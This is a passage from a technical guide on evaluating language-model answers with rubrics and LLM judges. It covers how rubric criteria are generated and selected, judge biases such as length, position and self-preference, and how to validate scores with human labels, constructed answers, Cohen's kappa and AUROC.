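Without such material, the results are much worse. Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, write rubrics for HealthBench questions and compared the resulting scores with those from the physicians' rubrics. When the prompt contained only the question, the Spearman correlation was 0.43. Their method, RubricRAG, adds physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions to the prompt. This raised the correlation to 0.55, which is still too low for the model's rubrics to replace the physicians'.

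Some of the errors are basic. When given no examples, the model wrote ten items for the woman in labour, with positive points adding up to 17 and negative points to −17. But it worded all five negative items as good behaviour, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" (−2), so a perfect answer would meet all ten items and score 0. Mistakes like this may explain why the average score was −0.035 with rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. RubricRAG made the same mistake in one item for this question. It also tended to repeat itself, for example by rewarding advice to transfer the patient and separately penalizing answers that lacked it.

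Rubric items can also come from survey articles. Yifei and colleagues used surveys to write about 160,000 items for research questions in 75 fields. When a model wrote items from the question alone, experts found 11% of them empty, unclear or wrong, and some referred to papers that don't exist. Items based partly on the surveys had fewer of these faults. Using the rubrics raised a judge's agreement with experts on which of two answers was better from 71% to 74%. Two experts agreed 84% of the time, so the rubrics closed about a quarter of the gap. The 74% result came from combining the rubric score with the judge's direct assessment of the answers.

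Karkehabadi and colleagues found in November 2026 that choosing criteria can be harder for a model than producing them. They studied rubrics for reports on companies and contracts before a business deal. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the documents in several ways, such as by contract clause, by company or person, and by stated fact. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each of four test tasks, and together the candidates covered 87.6% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while producing more candidates with the existing search methods added at most 1.5.

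Marking a report against 400 criteria is impractical, but ranking the candidates and keeping the top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. Choosing 60 with the experts' rubric in view covered 87.6%, as much as the full set of candidates, so the low coverage came from the ranking rather than from a lack of suitable candidates.

Much of this failure may come from the ranking method, which favoured candidates that resembled many others. A list chosen this way can repeat the same requirement several times and omit one that came up only once. Two attempts to have a language model shorten the list also made it worse. But four tasks can't show that choosing is always the harder part, and GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which criteria matched, without a human checking its judgments. When given a single request, the same model produced a list that covered 78.2% of the experts' criteria on average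 across the three types of task, although this list wasn't limited to 60 items.

For now, a sensible approach is to have a model propose criteria from the reference answer and source documents, and an expert choose among them. The expert should also merge duplicates, check that every penalty describes a fault, and add criteria for anything that would disqualify an answer. The choice of model can still matter, since DRBench Pro's scores changed considerably when a different model rebuilt its questions and criteria.

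## How judges err and how to test any score on your own answers

A rubric leaves a judge less to decide, but the judge can still be wrong, and how often depends on the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers agreed with a human rater on 98% to 100% of short factual answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), automatic grades for a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners'. So an evaluator can't assume a judge that was accurate in one study will be as accurate on other questions.

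### Preference for longer answers

Judges often prefer longer answers, even to answers known to be correct. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (Chaudhary, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared three question-answering systems that use knowledge graphs, with GPT-4 marking their answers to 50 questions about ten documents out of 5. The dataset's own answers averaged 3.71, while the generated answers averaged between 4.17 and 4.66, depending on the system and on whether it had seen the marking criteria. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the rubric rewarding "bigger and fancier" generated answers over short, direct ones.

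Much of the problem came from the rubric, which covered content, organization, style and mechanics, so a correct one-line answer could lose marks on three of the four criteria even with an unbiased judge. The format also affected the results. When GPT-4 ranked all seven answers to each question side by side, it put the dataset's answer first 9 times out of 50, slightly more than the seven expected by chance. One version of a system that had outscored the dataset's answers on average never came first.

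GPT-4 was also more generous than a human expert in a separate test on a Shakespeare play. It gave full marks to 17 of 24 answers, while the expert gave full marks to none. The correlation between their marks was 0.415. All the questions were about the same two characters, so this is weak evidence about judges in general.

### Missing steps and false alarms

A judge may also fail to notice that part of an explanation is missing. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, removed between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each, and asked three judges to rate each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, a typical 13-step solution lost six steps, but the judges' average scores were still 2.91 to 3.29.

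The reference score for these solutions, 2.17, came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the three judges, so it isn't an independent standard. The comparison is still informative, because GPT-4.1 gave 2.17 when given the original solution and the removed steps, and 2.95 without them. A judge evidently detects gaps better when given what the solution should contain, which is a good reason to list the required links in the rubric.

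Mittal and Arike also replaced one step in each solution with a plausible step that didn't follow. In one test, the judge saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one. The table gives the percentage of altered and intact solutions in which each judge reported an error.

| Judge | One step: altered | One step: intact | Whole solution: altered | Whole solution: intact |
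|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 40.4 |

When the judges saw the whole solution, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions. Detection rates of around 90% therefore mean little unless the test also includes intact explanations. The judges identified the exact faulty step only 56% to 68% of the time. o4-mini was also more likely to miss an error in a step with few mathematical symbols, so errors in prose explanations may be harder to detect.

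Checking facts separately can reduce undeserved credit. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) compared two ways of finding which reference facts an answer contains. When Gemini 1.5 Flash received all the facts in one prompt, only 36% of the matches it reported on one set of list questions were real. It often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. When the same model checked a few likely matches at a time, 78% were real, and it missed fewer facts. Another model supplied the labels used to score both methods, but it had agreed closely with people on a smaller sample.

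### Position, context and the prompt

A judge can deduct more or fewer points for the same error depending on where it occurs. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of documents that were identical except for one sentence. The altered sentence had a "not" added, a name replaced, or "and" and "or" swapped. The models rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 100.

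GPT-4o and Gemma 4 lowered the score more when the change came in the first half of the document, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points on average. For the other five models, the difference was at most about one point. Surrounding the altered sentence with unrelated text usually raised the score, perhaps because nothing nearby contradicted the change.

The choice of model mattered much more. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90 points to 99% of pairs, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. Neither model is necessarily wrong, since most of each document was unchanged. But an evaluator who accepted answers at 90 would accept nearly all of these documents with GPT-5.6 Sol and reject most of them with GPT-4o. A rating of overall similarity is a poor way to detect one false sentence in a long answer.

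The prompt's definition of similarity also changed the scores. Gemma 4 gave negated pairs an average of 81 when the prompt described what each range of scores meant, and 91 when it didn't. With the scale that researchers use for human similarity ratings, which puts more emphasis on equivalence, the average was 64. Scores from different prompts are therefore not comparable, even if the model and answers are the same.

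A fourth prompt had Gemma 4 extract triples from both documents, and a program then calculated the overlap between the two sets. This method failed a basic check, although it looks more objective. Two identical documents should score 100, and they almost always did under the other prompts, but under this one they averaged 58. In one case, the model used "the half-built sloop" as the subject of a triple the first time and the ship's name, "Stork", the second time, so the program counted these as different facts. The same check is worth running for anyone who measures triple coverage with a language model.

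### A judge's own answers and shared errors

Some judges overrate their own answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared five judges with human experts and found that, on average, judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when it had a correct reference written by a person.

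Other evidence on whether models favour their own answers is mixed. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) had four models mark one another's answers to scientific questions, and none favoured its own. All four gave the highest marks to the same model, Qwen 2.5. However, this comparison used average marks without human labels, so a judge could have overrated its own wrong answers and still given a stronger model a higher average.

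Choosing a judge from a different developer may not prevent it from favoring some models' answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to whether the judge's own model family wrote it. An evaluator can test for the preference by comparing how often the judge accepts wrong answers from each model.

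Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts that one judge got wrong. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In C2-Faith, the judges' misses overlapped much less, so a panel could have caught over 98% of the altered steps. However, accepting every judge's objections would also have added false alarms.

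### Questions the judge cannot answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own ability to answer the question. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this matters using 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an established chatbot benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the experts (Cohen's kappa), with separate results for questions each judge had itself answered correctly and incorrectly.

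| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that a judge answered incorrectly itself, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. An expert's reference restored most of the agreement, even for the small Qwen model. These models are old, and a current judge would answer more of the questions correctly. But the problem could still arise when questions are hard for the judge, as they often are when someone tests a new model.

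The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. An unrelated reference did not cause a similar drop. GPT-4o's own answers, once checked by people, worked nearly as well as the experts' references (0.61 compared with 0.69). Checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench contained errors.

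A reference can also make judging worse when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped judges mark questions with a single answer. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained by showing the judge the article. A true statement missing from the reference summary may look like an error to the judge.

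For such tasks the judge needs the source. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a system replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this reply found no errors in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, its output noted that one of them included a price range. For the pump question, the judge should have the plant's records as well as the reference answer.

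### Labelling a sample of answers

An evaluator can test similarity, coverage and judge scores by comparing each with human labels on the same answers. About 100 real answers are enough to start. They should come from every model being compared and include plenty of wrong answers.

Two people then independently mark each answer right or wrong, and also mark explanations against the rubric. They should do this before seeing any automatic score. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends letting people judge first because they may otherwise rubber-stamp the model's output.

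The evaluator should keep both sets of labels, because an average can hide a real disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because it left out the decisive legal provision. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. These marks are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but they don't show whether leaving out the provision should fail the answer.

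If the two people often disagree, the evaluator should clarify the rubric before testing any score. Some disagreements will remain because an answer is open to interpretation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that forcing a single correct label in such cases can lead an evaluator to pick a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the best choice. It is fairer to check whether the judge differs from people more than people differ from one another, as *BenGER* (2026) does for German legal essays.

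### Adding constructed answers

Real answers may contain too few of the errors that matter, so the evaluator should also write test answers. For each of about 20 questions, these should include right and wrong answers, each in wording close to the reference answer and in wording far from it, as in Frias's crossed design. They should also include a bare list of entities, an explanation with one link removed, and a right answer padded to twice its length. An evaluator with a knowledge graph can produce more errors by editing the graph's triples, as Semantic-KG does.

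The table gives a set for the pump question, scored the same way as earlier. The padding is "Many different factors can influence how industrial equipment performs, which is worth keeping in mind."

| Constructed answer | Good explanation? | Token F1 | Entity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, near: the reference with "shut" for "closed" | yes | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Right, distant: Answer B | yes | 0.19 | 0.25 |
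| Right, padded: the near answer plus 15 words | yes | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, near: Answer A | no | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, distant: "Its outlet was blocked, which trapped the liquid inside until friction heated it." | no | 0.14 | 0 |
| List: "P-101, suction valve, dry running, overheating" | no | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Link removed: "A closed suction valve made pump P-101 overheat." | no | 0.52 | 0.75 |

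The three good explanations and four bad ones make 12 pairs. On these pairs, token F1 has an AUROC of 0.63 and entity coverage 0.67, so both do a little better than guessing. These values depend on which answers the evaluator chose to write, and they don't show that token F1 can't separate the two near answers or that entity coverage gives the list full marks. It is therefore better to report results separately for each kind of constructed answer, and to keep these answers out of the calculations on real ones.

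A few more controls take almost no effort to add. *GPBam* (2026), a German law benchmark, has its judges score the reference answer itself, the reference for another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. A correct answer with one invented detail is also worth including, since the judges in the graph-to-text study missed nearly all such additions.

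When a judge rejects an answer containing a constructed error, the evaluator should read the judge's explanation. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges can spot outdated documents and gives credit only if the judge's reason is right, because judges easily flag a document for the wrong reason. A judge that rejected Answer A for not mentioning cooling would have reached the right verdict without detecting the wrong valve.

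### Cohen's kappa

To see how Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, suppose people call 60 of 100 answers right and 40 wrong, and the judge agrees with them on 52 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| People: wrong | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (52 + 33)/100 = 0.85. The judge marks 59% of the answers right. If it had picked that 59% at random, it and people would both have marked an answer right in 0.60 × 0.59 of cases and wrong in 0.40 × 0.41 of cases.

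chance agreement = 0.354 + 0.164 = 0.518

kappa = (0.85 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.69

So the judge achieved 69% of the possible improvement over chance.

The same kappa can correspond to different raw agreement if chance agreement differs. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests models on Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 rubric verdicts, but kappa was again 0.69 because chance agreement was higher there, at about 66%. The two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82, so the judge was somewhat less reliable than a second person. This comparison is more useful than the common convention that calls a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

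Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, with a kappa of 0.74. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those they rejected. The judge in BLUEX v2 was more often too lenient. The strict judge would be safer for filtering out dangerous advice, even if its kappa were lower.

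### AUROC, correlation and length

Kappa requires a verdict for each answer, so a similarity or coverage score needs a cutoff to separate right from wrong. The evaluator should choose the cutoff on half of the labelled answers and calculate kappa on the other half. AUROC needs no cutoff. For a judge that only labels answers right or wrong, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. In the example of 100 answers, this is (52/60 + 33/40)/2, or 0.85.

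If people gave marks instead of verdicts, the evaluator can calculate Spearman's rho between their marks and the score. Each criterion needs its own correlation. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) compared two judges on financial tasks. Their rank correlation was 0.944 for the accuracy of answers about company data, but between −0.03 and 0.29 for the clarity, recency and relevance of business briefs. The correlation for the briefs' citations was undefined because one judge gave all 25 responses the same score.

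Length can make a useless score look good. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers are long and 50 are short, and people accept 40 of the long ones and 20 of the short ones. A score that gave every long answer 1 and every short answer 0 would have an AUROC of 0.71, even though it ignores the answers' content. Within either group, its AUROC would be 0.50.

The evaluator should therefore sort the answers into bands of similar length and repeat the calculations within each band. If agreement is good overall but disappears within the bands, the score probably reflected length, as the judge's ratings may have in the Romanian study. The padded answers are a second check, because padding makes an answer longer without changing what it explains.

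### What a failed test implies

Each failure points to a different remedy, and some require a change of score.

| Failed test | What to do |
|---|---|
| The reference doesn't score near the top against itself | Fix the extraction or the prompt before running other tests |
| Wrong answers in near wording outscore right ones in distant wording | Don't mark answers by similarity; use it at most to set aside off-topic replies |
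| A bare list scores as high as an explanation | Use coverage only to measure breadth, and add items for the causal links |
| Removing a link doesn't lower the score | Make each link a rubric item and have the judge quote the words that state it |
| Padding lowers a similarity score | Extract the short answer first, or have a judge match it to the reference |
| Padding raises a judge's mark | Remove general items on style and detail, and mark the required claims one by one |
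| AUROC is high but kappa is low | Keep the score and change its cutoff |
| Agreement is poor on hard questions only | Give the judge a checked reference or the source |
| The judge accepts more wrong answers from one model than from another | Don't use it to rank those models |

Rewriting the judge's prompt after a failure may correct its scores on the constructed answers but not on others, so the evaluator should repeat the test on new questions. D'Souza and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a small judge on examples. Before training, the judge scored answers above 4 out of 5 for correctness even after the researchers had inserted unrelated sports news. Training it only on deliberately faulty answers made it too harsh on good ones, and it became reliable only after training on both. A test set should therefore also include both good and faulty answers.

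### How many answers the test needs

With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.69 is about 0.54 to 0.83, so the test can't show whether this judge is worse than a second person whose kappa is 0.82. With 400 answers and the same results, the interval would be about 0.62 to 0.76. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions.

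Dividing the sample increases the uncertainty. For an AUROC of 0.75, the interval is roughly 0.66 to 0.84 with 60 right and 40 wrong answers, but roughly 0.56 to 0.94 in a length band with 15 right and 10 wrong. A sample of 100 can support about two bands at most. Small samples also limit tests on constructed answers. A judge that catches the missing link in all 20 explanations could still miss as many as 14% of such gaps.

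The labelled sample can also correct a judge's results on a larger set. The judge in the example accepts 86.7% of right answers and 17.5% of wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of a model's answers, the estimated share of right answers is

(0.70 − 0.175) / (0.867 − 0.175) = 0.76

This estimate assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into a statistical model and lets them vary between kinds of answers.

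*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.
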